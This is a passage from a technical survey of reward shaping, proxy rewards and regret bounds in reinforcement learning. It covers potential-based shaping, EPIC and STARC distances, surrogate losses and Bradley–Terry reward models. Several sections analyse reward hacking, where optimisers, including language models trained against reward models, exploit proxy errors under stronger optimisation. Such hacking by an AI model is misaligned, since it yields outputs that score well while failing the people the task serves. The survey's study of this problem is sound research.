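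Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this fails because the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials. The potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode. If the simulator stops a car halfway round the track, the designer must use zero for that position in that run, but the position keeps its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

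Under this rule, a car that crashes 60 metres from the finish gets a final shaping reward of 60k, so its total shaping reward equals that of a completed lap. With the time penalty, a crash after 5 steps therefore still scores higher than a 400-step lap. Shaping preserves the flaws of the true reward along with its optimum, so the true reward has to include a penalty for crashing. Without discounting, that penalty would need to exceed 395 points here.

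Leaving the potential at −60k when the car crashes would add a crash penalty that grows with the remaining distance, much like the penalty for unfinished plans in *EVORA*. This would change the objective. The new objective may be sensible, but the designer should check that the penalty is large enough.

The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the one in the return. If the designer rewards Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but discounts the return, an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) is left over at each step. With a distance potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the ordinary progress reward. When that reward is added to the time penalty, the slower driver, A, scores 121.0 points and driver B scores 116.5.

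When there is no discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop. Otherwise, a run could continue forever without its total reward settling on a value.

### When the potential is the optimal value

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s. If the designer uses it as the potential, the average shaped reward for an action is

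average of R + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

By Bellman's equation, this is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so a program acts optimally even if it is trained with a discount factor of zero and considers only the next reward. In racing with an undiscounted time penalty, it equals the negative of the step cost that made the greedy rule optimal earlier.

In the row of four states, the optimal values are 97, 98, 99 and 100. A forward move earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0 and a backward move earns −2. The final move earns 100 − 100 = 0.

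Even a rough estimate of V* can guide learning. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where a program loses one point per move, and each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated that the program gets about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per move, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as a potential, and also tried half that potential. For a grid where the program had to collect numbered flags in order, they estimated the remaining journey from the number of flags already collected.

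### Shaping as a head start

Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. After a step with reward r, the program moves the Q-value for that state and action towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a program that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s.

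Given the same experience, both programs correct their tables by the same amounts. For the program with shaping, the gap between the new target and the old estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

In the other program, the two potentials come from the table instead of the reward, but the expression is the same. The tables start Φ(s) apart and always change by equal amounts, so they stay Φ(s) apart. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest value. Both programs therefore behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on differences between the Q-values in a state, as most common rules do.

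A poor potential can therefore slow learning, just as poor initial estimates can. Wiewiora notes that the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low, but grows only polynomially in a predictable environment if they are too high. In programs that use neural networks instead of tables, one update can alter the estimates for many states. Bahrpeyma (2026), in a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming that the equivalence extends to these programs.

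### Other changes that preserve the optimum

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A change that preserves only the order of individual rewards can reverse that ranking. For example, rewards of 5 and 5 have a higher total than 8 and 1, but squaring each reward makes the totals 50 and 65.

Adding a constant c to every reward also keeps the best policy in an endless task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that this is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). But in an episode that can end, the last state must have a potential of zero, so the equivalence fails. Adding 2 points per move to Klassen's example would turn the 1-point penalty for each move into a 1-point reward, and the program could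 collect points by moving back and forth.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another change, which depends on the probabilities of the next states. Suppose a car has a 50 per cent chance of holding its line through a corner. A designer can replace a reward of 10 for holding the line and 0 for sliding with a reward of 5 for either result, because the average is still 5. But if rain lowers the chance to 20 per cent, the original reward averages 2 and the replacement still averages 5, so the two may no longer have the same best policy. Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy even when the probabilities change.

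Skalse and colleagues also identify the complete class of rewards that share the same optimal policies in a given environment. A new reward R₂ belongs to this class if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

average of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the original reward. The function Ψ acts as the optimal value function for the new reward, so the condition says that the original optimal actions, and no others, must achieve that value.

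This class includes rewards that are very different from the original. In the row of four states, a designer could give no reward for forward moves, subtract 50 points for a step back from the second state, and subtract 1 for any other step back. Going straight to the goal is still best, with Ψ = 0 everywhere. But a run with two steps back from the third state would score −2 under the new reward and 93 under the true one, while a run with one step back from the second state would score −50 under the new reward and 95 under the true one. The new reward therefore has optimum agreement but not ordering agreement. Constructing such a reward generally requires knowing which actions are optimal.

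Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can change the ranking of individual runs from different starting points. For example, a potential based on distance to the finish adds more to a run that starts farther away. If people will compare single runs, the designer also needs to give every starting state the same potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change preserve preferences between all probability distributions over runs: this restricted shaping, positive scaling, and changes to rewards the program can never encounter.

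### What happens when the learner is imperfect

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not how quickly a program finds them. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run at commanded speeds, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They compared the basic reward alone with two ways of encouraging the robot to keep its body upright, its height at 0.6 metres and its legs symmetrical. The direct method gave a bonus at each step for being in a desirable position. The potential-based method used the same bonuses as potentials, so it rewarded the robot for improving its position.

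In ten training runs each, all three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds. The potential-based version was only slightly faster and better, but its results were more consistent. The variance between its runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 without shaping.

Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large direct bonuses, the robot performed the task worse in order to collect them. A large bonus for staying upright was especially harmful, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. The potential-based version was much less sensitive to the weights, but the robot followed the height target less closely, running at an average height of 0.639 metres compared with 0.596 under direct bonuses.

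The experiment departed from the exact form of the theorem by setting γ to 1 in the shaping term and keeping it at 0.99 in the rest of the training, because Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping term could make learning unstable. By the formula for mismatched discount factors, this leaves an extra reward of 0.01Φ(s′) at each step, one hundredth of a direct bonus with the same weight. This extra reward could therefore alter the optimum, but it changed the reward much less than direct bonuses did.

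Both kinds of shaping also corrected the robot's gait. Without shaping, the robot often turned its legs inward and then fell in fast turns. It probably turned them inward because this made falls less likely early in training. If the leftover reward was too small to matter, the unshaped program had settled on a policy that was suboptimal for its own reward, and potential-based shaping helped find a better one.

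Discounting can make learning unstable by reversing the sign of a shaping reward. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to 100.5 gives 99.495 − 100 = −0.505, although the state has improved. With negative potentials, the reward can be positive even when the state has not improved. A car that stands still 4,000 metres from the finish earns 40 points per step under the distance potential with k = 1. Moving forward earns more, so the best policy is unchanged, but a program that has only tried standing still receives a large positive reward and may keep doing so.

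Müller and Kudenko show that this depends on the program's initial Q-values. They used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid, which should make learning as easy as possible. When all Q-values started at 1 or −1, the program did not converge within 100,000 steps. With high initial values, it had to try every action before it could recognise the best one. With low initial values, it tended to repeat whichever poor action it had tried first. When the values started at zero, the program converged quickly, although its performance took many more steps to stabilise.

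They propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, chosen to match the initial Q-values and the usual reward per step. In another grid experiment, only the matching constant led to convergence within 250,000 steps. But when each step carried a one-point penalty, this constant worked in some runs and failed in others. With γ = 0.95 and initial values of zero, the constant lowers the potential of every non-final state by 20, so any move that ends an episode earns 20 points more. Some programs kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. With unlimited training, they would have found the real goal.

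### Shaping that depends on actions or changes over time

Some useful shaping rewards do not naturally take the potential-based form. Exploration bonuses, for example, reward a program for reaching unfamiliar states, so they shrink with each visit to the same state. Designers can make such a bonus preserve the optimal policy by giving it as usual and subtracting the accumulated total at the end of the episode. The subtraction must be larger than the original bonus because later rewards are discounted more heavily. At γ = 0.99, cancelling one point from the first step of a 1,000-step episode takes a penalty of about 23,000 points on the last step.

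Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this method in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where points are so rare that programs usually need an exploration bonus to find any. The final penalty became so large that the program never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus soon after giving it worked better, but still did worse than the ordinary bonus, which isn't guaranteed to keep the best policy. A third method gradually reduced the bonus to zero halfway through training. It did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus approached zero.

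Forbes and colleagues propose correcting the bonus only when it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, or make one of the best actions look worse than it is. The total bonus can then depend on the program's actions, which potential-based shaping does not allow. They prove that some optimum-preserving rewards of this kind have no potential-based equivalent. The correction uses information about action values in the specific task, so this result does not contradict the converse proved by Ng and colleagues.

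All versions of the new method scored higher than the earlier optimum-preserving methods. A version that introduced the correction gradually also scored higher than the ordinary bonus, a statistically significant difference over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). Gradual introduction makes sense because the correction relies on the program's value estimates, which are poor early in training. The proof assumes exact values and a learning method that does not settle on a policy when changing a single action would improve it. In practice, the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

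A designer may also want to improve the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this preserves the ranking of policies if the shaping reward is

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in use when the program leaves s and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential in use when it arrives at s′. The next step must then subtract that same arrival potential. If the program arrives in a state with a potential of 5 and the designer raises it to 8 before the next step, subtracting 8 leaves an uncancelled penalty of 3 points, before discounting.

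This mistake is easy to make because many modern programs store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma explains that recalculating only the potential of the state where a stored step ends breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both potentials with the current version of the potential function restores the form of the original theorem until the function is next revised. Each revision then gives the program a new learning problem with the same optimal policies but different Q-values, and the theorem does not cover whether the program's estimates will keep up with these changes.

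## How close a proxy must be to the true reward

Most proxies are not exact transformations of the true reward. A designer may leave out tyre wear, measure progress along an inconvenient line, or learn the reward from recorded examples. The proxy's best policy can still be nearly optimal, but whether this is guaranteed depends on how the designer measures the proxy's error. If the error in return is small for every policy, the proxy's best policy is guaranteed to have low regret. The average error over collected data is much easier to check, but keeping it small doesn't guarantee low regret.

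### When every return is nearly right

Suppose the proxy return and the true return differ by at most e for every policy. The best policy under the proxy then has a regret of at most 2e. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the proxy. Then

J_true(π̂) ≥ J_proxy(π̂) − e ≥ J_proxy(π*) − e ≥ J_true(π*) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. For example, if a simulator predicts every lap time to within 0.1 seconds, the policy with the fastest predicted lap is at most 0.2 seconds slower than the fastest possible. Without further information, no smaller bound holds, because the simulator might predict 80.1 seconds for two policies that lap in 80.0 and 80.2 seconds, and the designer might pick the slower one.

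If training stops at a proxy return δ below the maximum, the regret is at most 2e + δ. By the same argument, the proxy can rank the worse of two policies higher only if their true returns differ by at most 2e.

An error that is the same for every policy causes no regret. Let D(π) be the proxy return minus the true return. The same steps show that the regret is at most D(π̂) − D(π*), so the bound depends only on the difference between the two policies' errors. In the earlier example, distance shaping added 200 points to both drivers' returns, so e is 200, but the regret is zero. A designer should therefore subtract any shared constant before measuring e.

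Errors in the reward add up over a drive. If the reward at each step is wrong by at most ε, the discounted return is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a progress reward wrong by up to 1 centimetre per step, the regret is at most 2 metres of discounted progress. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the same term in its bound for policies trained in a learned model of the environment, plus terms for errors in that model.

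### Small average errors

Checking every policy is rarely possible, so designers usually compare the proxy with the true objective on collected data and report the average error. For example, a team might have recorded 1,000 laps, one of which cut across the grass.

| Route | True lap time | Predicted lap time | Share of recorded laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing line | 80 s | 80 s | 99.9% |
| Across the grass | 88 s | 78 s | 0.1% |

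The average error is 0.01 seconds. If the error were at most 0.01 seconds for every policy, the regret could not exceed 0.02 seconds. But a program that minimises the predicted time drives across the grass on every lap, and its regret is 8 seconds. The largest error is 10 seconds, so the 2e bound guarantees only that the regret is at most 20 seconds.

Optimisation changes which routes the policy takes, and so which errors matter. If a policy takes no route more than C times as often as that route appears in the data, its average error is at most C times the average error in the data. The grass policy takes a route 1,000 times as often as the recorded drivers did, so its average error can reach 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 seconds. When C is small, researchers say that the data has good coverage of the policy. If the designer measures the mean squared error instead, the limit on the policy's average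 error is √(C × mean squared error). Here the mean squared error is 0.1, so the limit is again √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10 seconds.

The regret is at most the average error under the chosen policy plus the average error under the best one. If the task has finitely many states and actions, and the data includes every action in every state, then C has a fixed upper limit and the regret is guaranteed to fall to zero as the average error on the data does.

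No fixed limit above zero on a proxy's average error is small enough for all data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a proxy can be wrong by a full point on an action that makes up 1 per cent of the data and still have an average error of 0.01. If that action is worthless and the proxy gives it the highest score, the optimiser will choose it every time. An error limit of 0.001 allows the same failure with an action that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data.

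The guarantee can also require impractical accuracy. Suppose the data covers 1,000 combinations of state and action equally, and γ is 0.99. An average error of ε could then mean an error of 1,000ε on one combination, and so a regret of up to 200,000ε. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 this way requires an average error of at most 0.0000005. A racing car has continuous speeds and positions, so the data cannot include every combination.

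The choice of test data also matters in practice. Developers of language models often train a reward model to score responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared ways of predicting which reward model would give the best results. Accuracy on prompts close to those used in training predicted this much better than accuracy on a general benchmark.

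### Why ordering agreement is so rare

A designer might instead accept errors of any size, as long as the proxy never ranks two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) shows that this condition, ordering agreement, is demanding. The paper calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Whether such a pair exists depends partly on which policies the designer considers.

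In the earlier cleaning example, a proxy that ignored the kitchen had ordering agreement with a reward for all three rooms only because each robot followed a fixed plan. Suppose one robot cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first robot earns 1 point under each reward. The second averages 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

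Skalse and colleagues consider all policies, including those that choose actions at random, in any task with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if two rewards never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, then either the rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy therefore either matches the true ranking exactly, as potential-based shaping does, or ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

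The proof relies on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits weighted down by discounting. If F(s, a) is this discounted frequency, the policy's return is

J = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions

The return is thus a linear function of the occupancy measure.

In a task with a single decision, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action. Suppose a driver can take three paths through a bend, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Every policy is a point in a triangle with A, B and C at its corners, and a policy that mixes only two paths lies on the edge between them. Returns are linear in these probabilities, so policies with the same return lie on a straight line across the triangle.

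Under the true reward, always taking B earns 2 points, and so does taking A two-thirds of the time and C otherwise. The line of equal true return runs from corner B to that point on the opposite edge. Under the proxy, B earns 1 point, and the line of equal proxy return from B meets the edge where the driver takes A one-third of the time. Any policy on the edge between these two points ranks below B under the true reward and above it under the proxy.

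| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 1 |
| A or C with equal probability | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing all such reversals requires the two lines to meet the edge at the same point. The proxy's value for B must then lie two-thirds of the way from its value for C to its value for A. If C is 0 and A is 3, B must be 2, which makes the proxy equal to the true reward.

In larger tasks, the triangle becomes a shape with more dimensions, but the argument is similar. A policy that takes every action with some probability lies inside the shape, so small changes can move it in any direction. If the surfaces of equal return for the two rewards cross at that policy, a nearby policy has a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other.

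Considering only good policies does not help. Suppose one driver takes A 90 per cent of the time and B otherwise, while another takes A 95 per cent of the time and C otherwise. The first driver has a higher true return than the second (2.9 against 2.85) but a lower proxy return (2.8 against 2.85). Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when only policies within some fixed distance of the optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

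A proxy can differ more from the true reward when the set of policies is finite. If the driver must always take the same line, the proxy's value for B can be anything from 0 to 3, although B ties with another line at 0 and at 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies with ordering agreement but a different ranking exist for finite sets in general. They gradually turn the true reward into its opposite, avoiding any reward that ties all the policies. The first change in the ranking must be a tie, and the reward at that point has ordering agreement with the true reward. This construction needs at least three policies whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, the first tie would include both.

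Even when only deterministic policies are compared, there may be little room for simplification. Skalse and colleagues examined a task with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies, and any reward that ties three of the policies ties all four. Many learning programs also adjust action probabilities gradually during training, so they pass through policies to which the stricter theorem applies.

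### When a wrong ranking matters

The theorem rules out ordering agreement for nearly all inexact proxies, but not optimum agreement. In the corner example, A is the best line under both rewards, and a driver who learns to take it every time has no regret. This holds for any proxy value of B below 3.

The difference matters when training stops early, as in the earlier example of cautious and reckless driving. It also matters when a designer uses the proxy to choose between two finished policies, neither of which is optimal.

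A proxy with the right optimum can also fail if that optimum becomes unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned to rank A first but C above B. The program behaves correctly as long as it can reach A. If A is unreachable after deployment, it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

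The theorem does not establish how large the reversals are or whether training will encounter them. In the example with two nearly optimal drivers, the wrong choice loses only 0.05 points. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A complicated policy with a high true return and a low proxy return is enough to make two rewards hackable, although a program trained on the proxy is unlikely to find it. They suggest counting only reversals above a chosen size. The 2e bound gives one such limit, because no reversal can lose more than 2e.

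### Measuring the distance between rewards

A designer would like to check a proxy before training on it, because training takes weeks and a poor result could come from the optimiser rather than the proxy. Comparing the proxy with the true reward number by number doesn't show whether they have the same optimum. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Changing the reward for braking early from 0.001 to −0.001 is a tiny numerical difference, but it reverses the optimum.

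Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over states S and S′ and actions A that the computer draws at random. Adding any potential-based shaping to R changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

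√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for rewards that are perfectly correlated and 1 for exact opposites. Positive scaling doesn't affect it.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the proxy's best policy is at most

16K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ)

The size is the root-mean-square reward. K measures coverage, meaning that at every time step, each reward's best policy makes any given transition at most K times as often as it appears in the chosen set. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, so returns lie between −100 and 100. Even with K at its minimum of 1, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 20 only if the distance is at most 0.0125, which means a correlation of at least 0.9997. The bound shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to guarantee low regret for most practical proxies.

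EPIC doesn't use the probabilities of the next states, so the designer can apply the bound to an environment that the program hasn't encountered. But parts of the rewards that no policy can affect can dominate the distance or hide differences that policies can affect. Suppose a car holds its line half the time, whatever the driver does, and the reward is 100 if it holds and −100 if it slides. One designer adds a point for early braking and another adds a point for late braking. The correlation between the two rewards is about 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is only 0.005, but the best driver under one reward is the worst under the other.

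Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, correct for this by using the environment's transition probabilities. Their method, Standardised Reward Comparison, has many versions. One replaces the reward for each state and action with

average of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the expected return of a fixed reference policy. The average is over the next states S′ that can actually follow. This removes shaping, and also differences such as the 100-point rewards for holding the line, which average to zero. The method then divides each result by its size, to remove scaling, and measures the distance between the two.

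In the corner example, suppose the reference policy chooses each line equally often. Subtracting the mean turns the true rewards into 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3, and the proxy rewards into 5/3, −1/3 and −4/3. After scaling, the straight-line distance between them is 0.38, out of a possible range of 0 to 2, and the angle between them is about 22 degrees.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst regret in a given environment:

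L × range × d ≤ worst regret ≤ U × range × d

The range is the gap between the best and worst true returns, and L and U are constants that don't depend on either reward. The worst regret covers every pair of policies for which the proxy ranks the second at least as high as the first. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Because of the lower limit, STARC measures how well the proxy and the true reward agree on the ordering of policies. A large distance does not mean the proxy's best policy is bad. In the corner example, the proxy's best policy has zero regret, although the worst regret is 1 point, one-third of the range. That worst case occurs when a driver switches from always taking B to taking A one-third of the time and C otherwise.

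In practice, the distance still predicts the regret of optimal policies fairly well. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance, and 0.873 for a STARC distance that measures size differently.

The distance is harder to measure in large environments, because it has to be estimated from samples. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value was zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The rewards were in the expected order, so the estimates could help a designer choose between proxies, but they are too inaccurate for calculating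 a limit on regret, since even a perfect proxy was given a distance of 0.90.

### A positive result from classification

In classification, designers routinely optimise a proxy and can still prove that they reach the true optimum. A classifier assigns one of two labels, +1 or −1, to each case, such as an email that may be spam. The true objective is to minimise the share of wrong labels. This is hard to do directly, because a small change to the classifier usually leaves every label unchanged, so designers cannot tell which way to adjust it.

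Designers instead have the classifier compute a score f(x), whose sign determines the predicted label. They then minimise a surrogate loss φ(m), where the margin m is the score multiplied by the correct label. The margin is positive when the predicted label is right. One surrogate is the logistic loss, φ(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as the margin grows. It is also convex (its graph never curves downwards), which makes it much easier to minimise.

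*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) identifies exactly which losses lead to the right labels. Suppose a case has the label +1 with probability η. A loss is calibrated if, for every η other than one-half, the lowest average loss over all scores is below the lowest over scores that are zero or have the opposite sign to the more likely label. With η = 0.7, the average logistic loss is lowest at a score of 0.85, where it is 0.611. Among scores of zero or below, the lowest is 0.693, at zero. The same holds for every other η except one-half, so the logistic loss is calibrated.

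For a convex loss, it is enough to check that its graph has a single, negative slope at zero. A loss that always falls as the margin grows can still fail this test. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones, which has a kink at zero. If η is 0.4, the best score under this loss is zero, which doesn't identify the more likely label.

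Let R(f) be the classifier's error rate and R* the lowest possible error rate, and let R_φ(f) and R_φ* be the corresponding average losses. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

where the function ψ depends only on the loss. If the loss is calibrated, ψ is zero only at zero, so driving the average loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. The proof considers each case separately. Choosing the less likely label raises the average loss for that case by at least a certain amount, and averaging over the cases gives the bound.

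The table shows ψ for four losses. The last column gives the largest excess error rate the bound allows when the average loss is 0.01 above its minimum.

| Loss | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Excess error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | θ | 1% |
| Truncated quadratic | max(1 − m, 0)² | θ² | 10% |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵐ | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14% |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | at least θ²/2 | 14% |

Bartlett and colleagues also prove tighter bounds for problems where few cases have η close to one-half.

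A calibrated loss does not have ordering agreement with the error rate. Suppose one classifier labels 99 per cent of cases correctly with very large margins, but has a margin of −100 on the rest. Its average logistic loss is about 1. A second classifier gets every case wrong with a margin of −0.01, but its average loss is 0.698, so the loss ranks it above the first. This does not contradict the bound, because both losses are far above the minimum.

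### When the model is too simple

The proof allows f to be any function, so the score for each case can be chosen independently. Real models link the scores, so the model with the lowest loss may not have the fewest errors.

Suppose a team learns a reward from an engineer's preferences between pairs of laps. The model scores each lap as w times its top speed and has to learn the number w. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the engineer prefers a lap whose top speed is 1 unit higher. In the other 40 per cent, the engineer prefers one whose top speed is 10 units lower, because the faster car ran wide. Any positive w ranks 60 per cent of the pairs correctly. The average logistic loss is

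0.6 ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) + 0.4 ln(1 + e¹⁰ʷ)

This is lowest at w ≈ −0.24, which ranks only 40 per cent of pairs correctly. The 10-unit differences outweigh the more numerous 1-unit differences because a single w has to fit both. A model that could treat large and small differences separately would rank every pair correctly.

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues still holds here, but it is almost uninformative. The lowest loss this model can reach is 0.527, while a fully flexible model could get arbitrarily close to zero. For an excess loss of 0.527, the bound allows an excess error rate of up to 92 per cent, and the actual rate is 60 per cent. More data would not help, because the remaining loss comes from the model.

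### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many reward models learn from comparisons like the engineer's. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers option a to option b with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the person's true reward. Fitting r by maximum likelihood means minimising the logistic loss, with the difference between the two estimated rewards as the score. The loss is calibrated, so a flexible enough model with enough data should learn which option people usually prefer in each pair that the data includes.

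A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't fit the preference for each pair independently. If most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward can match all three preferences, because r(a) would have to exceed itself. The Bradley–Terry assumption rules out such cycles, but real preferences may contain them.

Comparing actions within one situation removes anything that shifts all their scores equally. Suppose rain lowers every driving line's score by 10 points in some sessions. A model fitted to the scores has to account for the rain, even though the rain doesn't change which line is best. The 10 points cancel in the difference between two scores from the same session. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this for numerical ratings and squared errors. If the model can represent the differences between actions but not the shared offset,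 the paper's error bound for fitting scores includes a term that more data does not remove, while its bound for fitting differences has no such term. For linear models, neither method is always better, because differences can be harder to estimate precisely.

A proxy can rank most pairs of options correctly and still produce a poor policy, because the policy has to pick the best option. This is easier if near-ties for first place are rare. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an upper bound on how often a program picks the wrong action, based on the squared error in the reward. Suppose the share of situations where the best action leads by less than t is at most proportional to t. The bound is then proportional to the fourth root of the squared error, so reducing the bound tenfold requires reducing the squared error 10,000-fold. If near-ties are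 rarer, the bound falls faster as the error shrinks. The error must be measured over all actions, including those that rarely occur in the data.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that maximising a learned reward can fail with any amount of data when some actions are rarely compared. They assume that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward that is linear in known features. The maximum-likelihood estimate's error on the kinds of comparison in the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. But in a four-action problem they construct, the policy that maximises this estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

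Suppose a poor action is worth 1 point less than the best one, and the data contains only one comparison of the two. The poor action has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, minimising the logistic loss puts its estimated reward as far above the best action's as the model allows, so the policy will always choose it. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27 points, even if the data contains a million comparisons of other actions.

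Zhu and colleagues propose a solution called pessimism, which calculates the lowest return that is plausible for each policy given the data, then picks the policy for which this value is highest. A single lucky win is weak evidence, so the poor action's lowest plausible return stays low. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's regret falls in proportion to 1/√n. The calculation is difficult for neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues argue that penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, a common precaution in training, has a similar effect. The penalty keeps the model closer to the responses that the comparisons cover.

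## What stronger optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

Optimising an imperfect proxy can improve the true result at first, then ruin it as the optimisation gets stronger. Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. It can happen even if the proxy stays the same, because stronger optimisation changes how often the program produces outputs that the proxy scores incorrectly.

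*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A program produces one of five outputs, such as answers to a question or lines through a corner.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

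The proxy is nearly accurate for the three common outputs and far too high for the two rare ones. Because those two are rare, the average error at the start is only 0.05.

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimise the proxy. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

| Draws (n) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
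|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the program keeps output c more than half the time, and the true reward more than doubles. With 1,000 draws, output e almost always turns up, and the program keeps it. A designer who watched only the proxy column would see steady improvement.

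### What one round of improvement gains

Another way to improve a policy is to collect many attempts, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) derives exactly how much this improves the policy when a proxy determines which attempts count as successes.

Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success after action a in state s, and let V(s) be the average chance of success from s under the current policy. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), so a positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average choice. Each action has both a true advantage and a proxy advantage, because success can be defined by the true reward or by the proxy.

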